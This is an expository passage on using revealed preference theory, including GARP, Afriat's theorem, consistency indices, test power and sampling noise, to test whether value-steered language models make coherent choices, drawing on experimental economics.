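# Testing whether value-steered language models have coherent revealed preferences

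## What choices can reveal about a steered model's values

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can act on a value named in its instructions. If a researcher tells a model to be generous and then asks it to divide a sum of money between itself and another person, the model may well give most of the money away. One such answer is little evidence of where the generosity comes from. The model may rank all the possible divisions and choose the highest-ranked one available. Or its answer may depend on the word "generous", on which person the question names first, or on which number looks largest, so that a slightly different question would lead to a quite different division. A researcher can separate these possibilities only by asking a series of questions and checking whether the answers fit a single ranking.

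Economists faced the same difficulty with shoppers, because they could record purchases but not tastes. They addressed it with revealed preference theory, which assumes that an agent ranks whatever it picks at least as high as everything else it could have had. A researcher gathers many choices made at different prices and checks whether any single ranking fits them all. The check needs no answer key. Andrews (2026) emphasizes this advantage in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes such tests for AI systems, since a researcher can invent any number of choice problems and the model's responses supply all the data.

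A ranking in this sense summarizes a model's behaviour, and the model need not consult anything like a list of outcomes. Paul Samuelson, the economist who began this line of work, made a comparison with physics in a lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018). A ball rolls down a slope as if to minimize a certain quantity, though nobody thinks the ball deliberates. The "as if" description is still useful because it lets an observer predict what comes next. Saying that a model acts on an ordering means that one ordering accounts for its choices from question to question.

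### Steering, and three properties to keep apart

The simplest way to steer a model is to write the value, or a character who holds it, into the model's instructions. Developers can also train the model, adjusting its weights (the numbers it acquires in learning) until answers that express the value become more likely. The tendency then persists without any instruction. A third method is to leave the text and the weights alone and change the model's activations, the internal signals it computes on the way to an answer. For example, researchers can add a fixed pattern that earlier measurements have linked to generosity, and control the strength of the steering by changing how much of the pattern they add.

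A consistency test treats each steering setting as a separate agent. A model can rank options differently under different prompts, or at half and full steering strength, without being inconsistent. Andrews therefore suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that batch.

Coherence means that a single preference ordering explains the model's choices within one fixed setting. Stability means that the same ordering still explains them when the wording, the format, the surrounding conversation or the random sampling of answers changes. Fidelity means that the ordering is the one the steering was meant to produce.

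A steered model can make coherent choices without following its instructions. If a model told to be generous keeps every point for itself, whatever the prices, its choices are perfectly coherent even though it has ignored the instruction. Andrews notes that coherence does not restrict which objective the choices serve, and that objective could be terrible. A model can also appear to follow its instructions without being coherent. It might give away 60 percent on average, as its instructions seem to ask, while its individual choices contradict one another so badly that no ranking of outcomes could explain them.

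An early experiment shows why stability needs its own test. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT at the time, on sets of 25 tasks. Each task was to divide 100 points between two uses at randomly drawn prices. In one version, the two uses were a payment to the decision maker and a payment to another, randomly matched person. The choices were highly consistent. But consistency fell significantly when the prices were given as the number of points needed to buy one unit instead of the number of units one point buys, even though the budgets were the same. It also fell when the model had to choose from a list of eleven divisions. The wording evidently affected the choices. However, the experiment scored each format separately, and a model could score perfectly in both formats while following a different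 ordering in each. A direct test of stability would pool the choices from both formats and check whether a single ordering fits them all.

### From single choices to chains of choices

In the basic setting, a model has a budget of, say, 100 points to spend on dollars for itself and dollars for another person. Each kind of dollar has its own price in points, and the researcher varies both prices. A bundle is a pair of dollar amounts, with the model's own listed first. The budget set contains every bundle that the points can buy.

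If the model chooses bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, economists call x directly revealed preferred to y. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) writes this as x R y. If y would have cost strictly less, x is strictly revealed preferred to y, written x P y. The strict version assumes local non-satiation, which means that near any bundle there is another the model likes better. So if y was strictly cheaper than x, the model could have afforded a bundle close to y that it liked better than y. Since it chose x over that bundle too, it must strictly prefer x to y.

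Suppose the model has 100 points to spend at each of two sets of prices. At prices (1, 2) it picks 20 dollars for itself and 40 for the other person, spending 20 + 80 = 100 points. At prices (2, 1) it picks 40 for itself and 20 for the other, spending 80 + 20 = 100. Each choice alone looks like one a person might make, and the first even looks generous, since the other person gets twice as much at twice the price. But at the first prices the second bundle would have cost only 40 + 40 = 80 points, so the first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the second. At the second prices the first bundle would also have cost 80, so the second is strictly revealed preferred to the first, and no ordering can rank each bundle above the other.

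A mechanical rule that puts 80 points wherever the larger price appears and 20 on the other side would produce exactly this pattern. The rule depends only on which price is larger, regardless of what each person ends up with, and neither answer alone would reveal it.

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out contradictions of this kind between two choices. If x is revealed preferred to y, then y must not be strictly revealed preferred to x. (Samuelson's original version was stricter: if x and y were different bundles, y could not be revealed preferred to x even weakly.) With only two goods, such as money for self and money for one other person, checking every pair of choices is enough, because any longer contradiction includes two choices that contradict each other. Dziewulski and colleagues report this result, which goes back to Rose in 1958.

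With three goods, it is no longer enough. Suppose a model divides 100 points among three recipients, A, B and C, at three sets of prices. The table shows what each of its three chosen divisions would have cost at each set of prices.

| Prices for A, B, C | Cost of (25, 0, 25) | Cost of (25, 25, 0) | Cost of (0, 25, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100, chosen | 75 | 125 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 125 | 100, chosen | 75 |
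| 2, 3, 1 | 75 | 125 | 100, chosen |

Any two rows are compatible. For example, in the first row the model preferred (25, 0, 25) to the cheaper (25, 25, 0), but in the second it could not afford (25, 0, 25), so its second choice could not contradict its first. Together, the three rows form a cycle in which the model prefers (25, 0, 25) to (25, 25, 0), (25, 25, 0) to (0, 25, 25), and (0, 25, 25) to (25, 0, 25).

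Economists detect cycles in preferences by following chains of comparisons. One bundle is indirectly revealed preferred to another when a series of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. The strong axiom, SARP, forbids any chain of direct comparisons between different bundles from returning to its starting point. The generalized axiom, GARP, allows a chain to return if the two bundles in every link cost the same, but forbids it if any link is strict. Formally, there must be no sequence with x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

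The difference between SARP and GARP matters for models because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) it chooses (90, 10) on one run and (10, 90) on another. Both cost 100, so each is revealed preferred to the other, but not strictly. This violates SARP but satisfies GARP, since a decision maker who cared only about the total paid out would be indifferent between the two. Counting such swings as instability therefore requires applying SARP or comparing repeated answers directly, because a GARP test won't detect them.

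Economists developed the axioms over more than four decades. Samuelson proposed the weak axiom in 1938 and believed it was sufficient for recovering the consumer's utility function, as *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) recounts. Houthakker added the missing condition on chains of choices in 1950. Both men assumed that an observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible price. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) contrasts this assumption with Afriat's later approach. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), a discussion paper that appeared in a journal in 1967, started from a finite list of purchases, which is all that anyone ever has. Afriat called the condition on that list cyclical consistency. Varian (1982),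 in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, named it GARP and turned the theory into a practical test that assumes no formula for the utility function.

### Afriat's theorem

A utility function assigns a number to every bundle, with higher numbers for bundles that rank higher. It explains, or rationalizes, a set of choices if each chosen bundle has a number at least as high as every other bundle in its budget. If the function is also locally non-satiated, the choices satisfy GARP. Utility never rises along a chain of revealed preferences, so a chain that included a strict preference and returned to its starting bundle would require that bundle to have higher utility than itself.

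Afriat's discovery was that the implication also runs the other way. For any finite set of budget choices, three conditions are equivalent. The choices satisfy GARP. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every one of them. And there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every observation t, such that for every pair of observations s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

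These are the Afriat inequalities, where xₜ is the bundle chosen in observation t, pₜ is the list of prices, and pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is the extra cost of xₛ over xₜ at those prices. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uₜ as the utility of the chosen bundle and λₜ as the value of one more point of income in that budget. So the utility of any other chosen bundle can exceed uₜ by at most λₜ times its extra cost. If that bundle is cheaper at prices pₜ, its utility must be below uₜ by at least λₜ times the saving.

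In the two-budget example, at each budget's prices, the bundle chosen from the other budget would have cost 20 points less than the one actually chosen. The inequalities therefore require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy. This means no formula for generosity fits both choices, as long as more money is worth having.

Fostel and colleagues argue in two steps that the absence of the circles GARP forbids is enough to guarantee a utility function. First, there must be a bottom observation, one where no other chosen bundle was strictly cheaper at that observation's prices. Otherwise, one could move from each observation to one whose bundle was strictly cheaper, and because the list is finite, the path would eventually return to an earlier observation and form a forbidden circle. Second, if suitable numbers already exist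 for the other observations, they can be extended to the bottom one. Its bundle gets a utility low enough to satisfy all the existing inequalities, and its λ is then made large enough to satisfy the new ones, which is possible because every other bundle cost more at its prices. Starting from a single observation and adding one at a time in this way supplies numbers for the whole list. Exact ties in cost need more care and account for much of the difficulty of the full proof.

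We can construct the utility function directly from these numbers. Each observation defines a plane, uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ), which rises with the cost of x at that observation's prices. The utility of a bundle x is the height of the lowest plane at x. At the chosen bundle xₜ, observation t's plane has height uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that no other plane is lower, so the utility of xₜ is uₜ. Any other bundle that was affordable in observation t has a height of at most uₜ on that observation's plane, so its utility cannot exceed that of the bundle the model chose.

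A model that always splits the money equally satisfies GARP. With 100 points, it picks (33⅓, 33⅓) at prices (1, 2) and the same bundle at prices (2, 1). The two choices cost the same at either set of prices, so no strict comparison arises. Setting both u's to 100 and both λ's to 1 gives the utility function min(a + 2b, 2a + b), where a is the model's own money and b is the other person's. GARP also holds if income differs between the budgets, because the larger equal split is better than the smaller one. An agent that cared above all about the worse-off of the two would also keep splitting equally as prices changed. Dziewulski and colleagues note that the only drawback of explaining such data this way is that the utility function has a kink at the chosen bundle.

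"Split equally" could also mean spending 50 points on each person. The model would then choose (50, 25) at the first prices and (25, 50) at the second. Each bundle would cost 125 points at the other's prices, which exceeds the 100-point budget, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and the choices again satisfy GARP. One utility function that explains them is the product of the two amounts. Equality therefore has two coherent versions, one in dollars received and one in points spent, and an experimenter who asked for it has to decide which they meant. A model that keeps everything, choosing (100, 0) and then (50, 0), also satisfies GARP.

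The constructed utility function should not be mistaken for the model's values, and Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into it. As the 50-point splitter shows, when no chosen bundle was available in any other budget, one can pick utility numbers that rank the observed bundles in any order. If any locally non-satiated utility function explains the data, then a continuous, concave and increasing one does too, so choices from ordinary budgets can never refute those properties. These choices therefore cannot distinguish a selfish model from a spiteful one that dislikes the other person's gains, since both would keep everything.

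Andrews observes that a model that satisfies GARP cannot fail any further test of this kind of rationality on the same data, because the axiom already captures everything that utility maximization implies for those data. Varian's method for checking GARP first works out all the indirect comparisons, then looks for a strict comparison that contradicts one of them. The computation grows as the cube of the number of choices, but for 25 choices it takes a computer no noticeable time. The test gives only a yes or no, so economists also use indices that measure how far choices are from satisfying GARP.

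Two of the theory's assumptions need checking when the subject is a language model. The first is some form of "more is better". Without it, the theory rules nothing out, since an agent indifferent between all bundles could choose anything. The second is that amounts are finely divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two goods sold only in whole units. At prices (3, 2) an agent buys one unit of the first good; at prices (2, 3) it buys one unit of the second. It buys the more expensive good each time, which violates GARP. Yet both choices are optimal for an agent that has 3 to spend and cares only about the total number of units, because the money saved on the cheaper good can't buy a second unit. An experimenter who lets a model answer only in large round amounts faces the same problem. Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 that the problem disappears if the agent can spend leftover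 money on something else that is divisible, since buying the more expensive good then leaves it with less of that.

### Menus without prices

Many steered models choose one action from a list, such as which message to send or which plan to carry out, instead of allocating a budget. *Revealed Preference Theory* (Richter, 1966) provides a theory for such choices that applies to options of any kind.

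Option x is revealed preferred to y if the agent chose x from some menu that also contained y, and strictly preferred if it did not also choose y from that menu. Like GARP, the congruence axiom rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference. Richter proved that the axiom holds exactly when there is a complete ranking of the options under which the agent chose all the top-ranked options in each menu and no others.

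For choices between pairs, the condition is that the choices contain no cycles. Suppose a model steered toward safety advises a factory on a faulty machine. It picks a shutdown over a slower speed, a slower speed over a warning sign, and a warning sign over a shutdown. If each pick was the only acceptable one, no ranking of the three actions can explain these choices. A model can also fail in another way when menus are larger. If it picks the shutdown from all three actions but the slower speed when the sign is removed, it has ranked each of those two actions above the other, even though the removed option was one it had not picked.

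Much depends on whether the chosen action was the only acceptable one. *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) compares the theorems of Richter and Afriat and finds that they assume different kinds of data. Richter assumes that the observer sees every option the agent would have been content with. Afriat needs only one choice from each budget, which may be one of several equally good ones. If a model names one action per menu and might have been indifferent, total indifference explains any choices it makes, including the factory cycle. Afriat's setting avoids this problem because a bundle strictly cheaper than the chosen one must be worse, but a list of actions without prices provides no comparable information.

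An experimenter can respond in several ways. One is to let the model declare a tie, so that a single answer means strict preference. Another is to present each menu many times and record every option the model picks. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) describes Richter's data in a similar way, as all the alternatives that the agent has ever chosen from a menu. But a model that picks the shutdown in 97 runs out of 100 and the sign in three would then count as indifferent between them, which is hard to believe, and the experimenter would have to decide on any cut-off for ignoring rare answers. A third option is to drop the single ordering and test whether a fixed mixture of orderings could produce the observed frequencies. Dziewulski and colleagues describe such a test, due to Kitamura and Stoye, for choices from budgets. A model that passes it but fails GARP would be behaving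 like a population of consistent agents, with a different agent answering each time.

Nishimura and colleagues offer another remedy, which suits questions about generosity. Their version of the theory lets the researcher state in advance that some options are clearly better than others, such as a division that pays both people more than another does. Any acceptable ranking must respect that order, so total indifference can no longer explain every choice. Choices from a list without prices then regain some of the power to test coherence that choices from a budget have.

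Each choice from a list of actions gives less information than a choice from a budget. Dividing a budget of points ranks the chosen division against every other division the budget allowed, while choosing from a pair ranks the chosen option against only one alternative. Choices from menus with no options in common also can't contradict each other, however erratic the model is. A test that uses listed actions therefore needs many overlapping menus before the absence of contradictions is much evidence of coherent preferences.

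## How far choices fall short of consistency, and whether a test could have caught it

Almost any model can pass a consistency test with few overlapping menus, but when there are many, a single slip is enough to fail. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with 50 budgets in which only 20 of 154 people passed. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, no participant satisfied GARP. Yet the median participant in that study committed 59 violations, against about 4,570 for simulated participants who chose at random, and a pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish the two groups.

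A researcher whose steered model fails a consistency test will want to know how badly it failed, and one whose model passes needs to know whether the test would have caught an incoherent model.

### Five measures of one contradiction

In the two-budget example above, a model with 100 points chose (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1), though each bundle would have cost only 80 points at the other's prices. Economists measure the size of such a contradiction in several ways.

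The most common is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in 1973. It uses a weaker notion of revealed preference. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

pₜ · xₛ ≤ e pₜ · xₜ,

which means that xₛ would have been affordable even with the budget cut to the fraction e. The comparison is strict if the inequality is strict. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP under this definition. In the example, both comparisons stay strict until the budgets shrink from 100 points to 80, so the CCEI is 0.80.

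Varian's index, from 1990, gives each budget its own fraction eₜ and uses the fractions closest to 1 that remove every violation. Here it is enough to cut one budget to just under 80 points and leave the other at full size. The Euclidean distance from the fractions (0.80, 1) to (1, 1) is 0.20.

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed counting choices instead. Their index is the size of the largest group of choices that satisfies GARP, divided by the total number of choices. In the example, each choice is consistent alone but the two together are not, so the index is 1/2.

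The money pump index comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who exploits the contradiction. The trader buys (20, 40) at the second prices for 80 points and sells it to the model at the first prices for 100, then does the same with (40, 20) in the other direction. For a cycle of n choices, the index is the trader's profit as a share of spending,

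MPI = Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where the bundle after the last one is the first. The profit here is 40 points on spending of 200, or 0.20. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, connect the sum that a trader could extract with how far a consumer falls short of maximizing utility.

The minimum cost index, introduced by Dean and Martin (2011) in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, combines counting with cost. It discards single comparisons between bundles, and each discard costs the difference in price between the chosen bundle and the rejected one. The index is the lowest total cost of discards that leaves no cycle, divided by total spending. Dropping either comparison in the example costs 20 points, so the index is 20/200, or 0.10.

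The table adds two cases. The first is the cycle among three recipients from the previous section, where each choice cost 100 points and the next bundle in the cycle would have cost 75. The second is a hypothetical case in which a model makes 25 choices of 100 points each and only the two in the example conflict.

| Measure | Value if consistent | Two budgets | Cycle of three | Two conflicting choices among 25 |
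|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Varian's index (distance) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Houtman-Maks | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Money pump (for the cycle) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Minimum cost | 0 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.008 |

The cycle of three is worse than the pair by the CCEI but milder by the Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices. The measures differ more in the last column, where adding 23 choices without any conflict leaves the CCEI unchanged, because one bad pair sets the score for the whole set. The Houtman-Maks index rises to 0.96, and would rise by the same amount whether the conflict involved 20 points or a fraction of one. In practice the measures often agree. Dean and Martin computed them for the grocery purchases of 977 households and found rank correlations of at least 0.80 between every two measures.

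The indices differ more in how hard they are to compute. A computer finds the CCEI by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and checking GARP each time, which takes little longer than checking GARP itself. Varian's index requires a search over a separate fraction for each budget. The Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices are NP-hard, meaning that with any known method, computing time may explode as the number of choices grows. However, Dean and Martin found that standard optimization software can handle data sets about ten times larger than economists' earlier methods could.

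The money pump index applies to one cycle at a time, and 26 choices allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a 2013 comment on the original paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues proved that the mean and median over all violations are computationally hard to calculate. They recommend the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly.

### What a score of 0.80 means

Many papers describe a CCEI of 0.80 as wasting 20 percent of one's income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal the agent could have reached for less. Utility cannot be that goal, since no utility function fits the choices. If the goal is to own the same bundles, the 20 percent figure is wrong. In Echenique's example, an agent spends 1 at each of two budgets and has a CCEI of 0.80, but buying each bundle at the other's prices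 would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35 percent.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by interpreting it more carefully. They ask whether each chosen bundle was the cheapest way to reach the utility it gave. If the CCEI is 0.80, there is a well-behaved utility function under which the agent could never have saved materially more than 20 percent of a budget without losing utility. Under any well-behaved utility function, there is also at least one budget where the agent could have saved 20 percent, or arbitrarily close to it. The score therefore bounds the possible saving on the worst budget but is a poor guide to the average one.

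On this reading, it doesn't matter whether an agent could have saved money by swapping bundles between budgets. An agent who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) satisfies GARP, although swapping the two bundles would have cut the total cost from 10 to 8. The agent may have had a reason to want more when prices were high, as people do at a festival. Echenique recommends the same wording to applied researchers.

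In 2020, Dziewulski gave the index a perceptual reading, in which the score reflects how different two bundles must be for the agent to tell them apart. The perceptual and monetary readings give the same number on ordinary budgets. They can differ when a price changes partway along the budget, because the point of change moves as the budget shrinks under the perceptual reading but stays in place under the monetary one. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) therefore reports results under both.

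Neither reading resolves Echenique's objection to ranking agents by their scores. Suppose Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. At the prices Echenique picks, both have a CCEI of 0.80. In another example, the agent whose two sets of tastes lie further apart even gets the higher score. This matters for steering because a model that abandons its assigned value on one question in ten is very different from one that abandons it on every other question. The Houtman-Maks index does distinguish the two agents, giving Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.5. Echenique recommends reporting several measures side by side.

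The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose the model again chooses (20, 40) at prices (1, 2), but splits the money equally at prices (2, 1), taking (33⅓, 33⅓). The equal split also costs exactly 100 points at the first prices, so the first bundle is revealed preferred to it. At the second prices the first bundle costs only 80, so the equal split is strictly revealed preferred to the first bundle, which violates GARP. But shrinking the first budget even slightly puts the equal split over budget there and removes the violation.

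The money pump index for the same two choices is 20/200, or 0.10. In an example from Echenique and colleagues with two such ties, the index can get arbitrarily close to 1 while the CCEI stays at 1. Round prices and simple rules like equal splitting make ties likely, but Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids them. Andrews also points out a weakness of money pump measures: they can jump. If the model had taken slightly more than the equal split, so that its second bundle cost 100.01 points at the first prices, there would be no violation and the index would drop from 0.10 to 0.

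### Whether the scores tell one agent from another

Even a score with a clear meaning is of little use for comparing agents if it changes with each measurement. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight data sets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and a value between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate.

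In the main experiment, 148 people divided money between themselves and their best friend in 40 choices, twice, using three screen layouts. The CCEI's reliability between rounds was 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the layout, and its reliability between layouts was about 0.4. After five months it was 0.51, and the Houtman-Maks index was about as reliable. Predicting a person's next score from their last one was roughly half as accurate as guessing the group average.

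Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability of consistency scores more to similarity among participants than to measurement error. Most participants were highly consistent, which left little difference to detect, and letting them revise their choices did not help. This explanation may not apply to *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, where scores varied but the correlation between two measurements was −0.03 for the CCEI and 0.02 for the money pump index. The correlations were higher for the Houtman-Maks index (0.30) and the minimum cost index (0.35), perhaps because a single bad choice affects them less.

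Aguiar and Kashaev cite the finding as an objection to Andrews's proposal to train models toward a higher CCEI. It is a weaker objection to testing whether one model under one steering setting is coherent, because that test doesn't depend on differences between individuals. But it is a reason not to read much into a gap between, say, 0.93 under one prompt and 0.96 under another. An experimenter can at least run the whole test on a model many times to see how much the score varies. Fatigue limits how often people can repeat it. In the main experiment of Nitsch and colleagues, 10 participants reported being very tired after the first round and 29 after the second.

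### Power

In 1987, Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating agents that choose at random from each budget and finding the share that violate GARP.

In the example with two budgets, an agent violates consistency only if it spends less than a third of its points on itself at prices (1, 2) and more than two thirds on itself at prices (2, 1). If every way of spending the points is equally likely, each event has a probability of 1/3, and both happen with a probability of 1/9. So 89 percent of random choosers would pass, which means the test has a power of 11 percent. With five choices at each set of prices, the power rises to about 75 percent, and with ten at each it reaches 97 percent.

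*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) compares a short test to a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student might pass by guessing. The choice of budgets matters as much as their number. If income varies widely while relative prices hardly change, one budget mostly contains the next, and contradictions become nearly impossible.

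Uniformly random choice is often a poor stand-in for an incoherent steered model, because steering narrows the range of choices, which can keep a test from detecting incoherence. Suppose a generosity prompt keeps the model's spending on itself between 30 and 50 points, and the model picks haphazardly within that range. It will never spend more than two thirds on itself, so it can't violate GARP on these two budgets, no matter how many times it is asked. The test has zero power against this model, even though Bronars's method gives 97 percent for 20 questions.

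Andreoni and Miller used a benchmark that accounts for this by building artificial participants from resampled choices of real ones. Nitsch and colleagues built 1,000 artificial participants this way and found that 91.8 percent failed GARP with 20 choices and more than 99.9 percent with 40. A researcher testing a steered model would resample that model's own answers and look for prices at which the resampled answers violate GARP.

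Testing two designs on random choosers can also fail to reveal a difference between them. In an example of Echenique's with three goods, an agent's tastes change between two budgets. With one pair of price lists, the change produces a CCEI of about 0.2. With another pair, which rearranges the same prices among the goods, it produces no violation. Random choosers fail equally often in both designs. A test can therefore have high power against random choice but none against the instability of interest, such as a model slipping back to its unsteered behaviour.

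When choices pass the consistency test, Andreoni and co-authors suggest finding the smallest change to the budgets that would have produced a violation. If a small change is enough, the test was sensitive.

Predictive success combines the pass rate with the power. Selten devised the measure, and Beatty and Crawford applied it to revealed preference in 2011. It equals r − a, where r is the share of real data sets that pass and a is the share of random ones that do. If 95 percent of a model's question batches passed on the two budgets above, where 89 percent of random choosers pass, predictive success would be only 0.06. A value near 1 means nearly all real data sets pass and nearly all random ones fail, while a negative value means random data sets pass more often than real ones.

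Dean and Martin apply the same subtraction to an index. To make their households' purchases consistent, they had to discard comparisons worth an average of only 0.16 percent of spending. The figure was also low, at 0.45 percent, for simulated households buying at random on the same budgets, so the households' low figure is weaker evidence of rationality than it appears.

### Comparing a score with shuffled choices

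Researchers often treat choices with a CCEI above some cut-off as consistent enough. Varian suggested 0.95, a figure familiar from significance tests, for "sentimental reasons". Choi and co-authors used 0.90 because most random choosers facing their study's budgets scored below it. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021; journal version *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, 2025) replaces the fixed cut-off with a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the agent picks the proportions of its bundle at random, without regard to prices. Only strong evidence against this hypothesis counts in favour of approximate utility maximization.

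The test shuffles the chosen bundles among the budgets, keeping the proportions of goods in each bundle but scaling it to use up its new budget. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose CCEI is at least as high as that of the real data. In one example, nine choices had a CCEI of 0.984, and 2.49 percent of the 362,880 possible orderings scored at least that high. This rejects random choice at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. For longer lists, a random sample of 10,000 orderings is enough.

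In the two-budget example, shuffling moves the 2:1 split to the first prices and the 1:2 split to the second, giving (50, 25) and then (25, 50). A model that spends 50 points on each person would make these choices, and they satisfy GARP, so random reassignment has made the choices more consistent. Two choices could never yield a significant result anyway, because there are only two orderings.

If the agent chooses at random, the test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejects randomness at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the number of choices. Its power grows quickly with the number of choices. In simulations with two goods and choices built to satisfy GARP at e = 0.95, the test rejected randomness in 2 percent of cases with six choices, 44 percent with ten and practically all with 20.

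The test cannot detect coherence in some steered models. A model that always gives both people the same number of dollars has the same proportions in every bundle, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1. The same happens with a model that keeps everything. Both models are perfectly coherent, and both are likely results of steering. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that fixed proportions are indistinguishable from randomness as they define it, and they exclude such preferences from their alternative hypothesis. Shuffling the shares of spending instead would only move the problem to a model that spends 50 points on each person.

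One way around this problem is to compare the model's choices with random choices from all the available options. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) does this with 1,000 random data sets for each model. A constant rule then scores well above the benchmark, provided random choosers mostly fail on the budgets used.

Two teams analysed the same set of supermarket records with opposite null hypotheses, and their results show how much that choice matters. Echenique and colleagues found that 396 of 494 households violated GARP, with money pump values centred on about 6 percent of food spending. They took rationality as the null hypothesis and, after allowing for errors in the recorded prices, could not reject rationality. Cherchye and colleagues took randomness as the null and, at the 5 percent level, rejected it for only 30 percent of households, even though the households' average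 CCEI was 0.95.

For many of these households, the records could reflect either a stable ordering with some error or no ordering at all. Experiments distinguish the two more often because the researcher controls the prices. In a laboratory study where 76 people each made 50 choices between keeping and giving, the same test rejected randomness for 82 percent. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) also finds more randomness in shopping records than in experiments. Anyone testing a steered model can set the prices too, so they have little reason to use a design that can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

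### When the model's answers vary by chance

A language model usually generates text by randomly drawing each word or word fragment from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely ones. At any temperature above zero, the model can give different answers to the same question, so it may violate GARP by chance.

Suppose a model aims to spend 50 points on each person, which is coherent, but its spending on itself varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the variation follows a bell curve and the test has ten questions at each set of prices from the example, the model will violate GARP in about 15 percent of tests. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that rises to about 80 percent. Asking more questions makes a test better at catching incoherence, but also makes a noisy model with a stable aim more likely to fail.

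One remedy is to keep consistency as the null hypothesis but allow for noise. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) does this for choices under risk. Its test calculates how large the errors must be to reconcile the choices with a rational agent, and rejects rationality only if errors of that size would be improbable. Cherchye and colleagues criticize tests of this type because the analyst has to know or guess the standard deviation of the errors. This is much less of a problem with a language model, since one can ask it the same question a hundred times and measure the spread of its answers.

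Treating the spread in answers as noise makes sense only if it looks like error. If a model answers (90, 10) on half its runs and (10, 90) on the other half, treating the answers as noise around an equal split would describe a choice it never makes. Averaging the answers before testing has the same drawback, although it is legitimate when the average behaviour is of interest. Gauthier and colleagues cite work by Allen and co-authors showing that, under a weak condition, the usual revealed preference tests apply to average choices.

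The random-utility test from the previous section, which checks whether choices fit a fixed mixture of orderings, suits the two-way split better. But a steered model could pass it while following the intended value only part of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but it tests only the model's most likely answers, which may describe the model poorly if people will use it at a higher temperature. It also brings the model closer to the assumptions of Gauthier and colleagues, who assume that budgets are drawn at random and that the agent's choices from them are not random. They want to find how many choices a researcher needs to detect a departure from rationality of a given size with a given probability. They assume that a small change in prices can't cause a large change in the chosen bundle. With enough randomly drawn budgets, any rule that fits the observed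 choices must then be close to the agent's true rule everywhere. If the true rule is far from rational, no rational rule can fit the choices, and the test will reject rationality.

The paper presents this mainly as a proof of what is possible, because the required number depends on how smooth the agent's choices are, which the researcher rarely knows. Language models may not choose smoothly at all. The mechanical rule from the previous section, which puts 80 points wherever the larger price appears, reverses the whole allocation when one price overtakes the other, so the guarantee does not cover a model that follows it. A researcher who suspects such a rule would do better to place some budgets just on either side of equal prices and look for the jump there.

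## How people fared in experiments on giving and risk

Economists tested generous people in this way two decades before anyone tested language models. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. People often give away a little under a quarter of the money. Because a single division can't reveal a stable ranking, Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving.

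### Dividing tokens at changing prices

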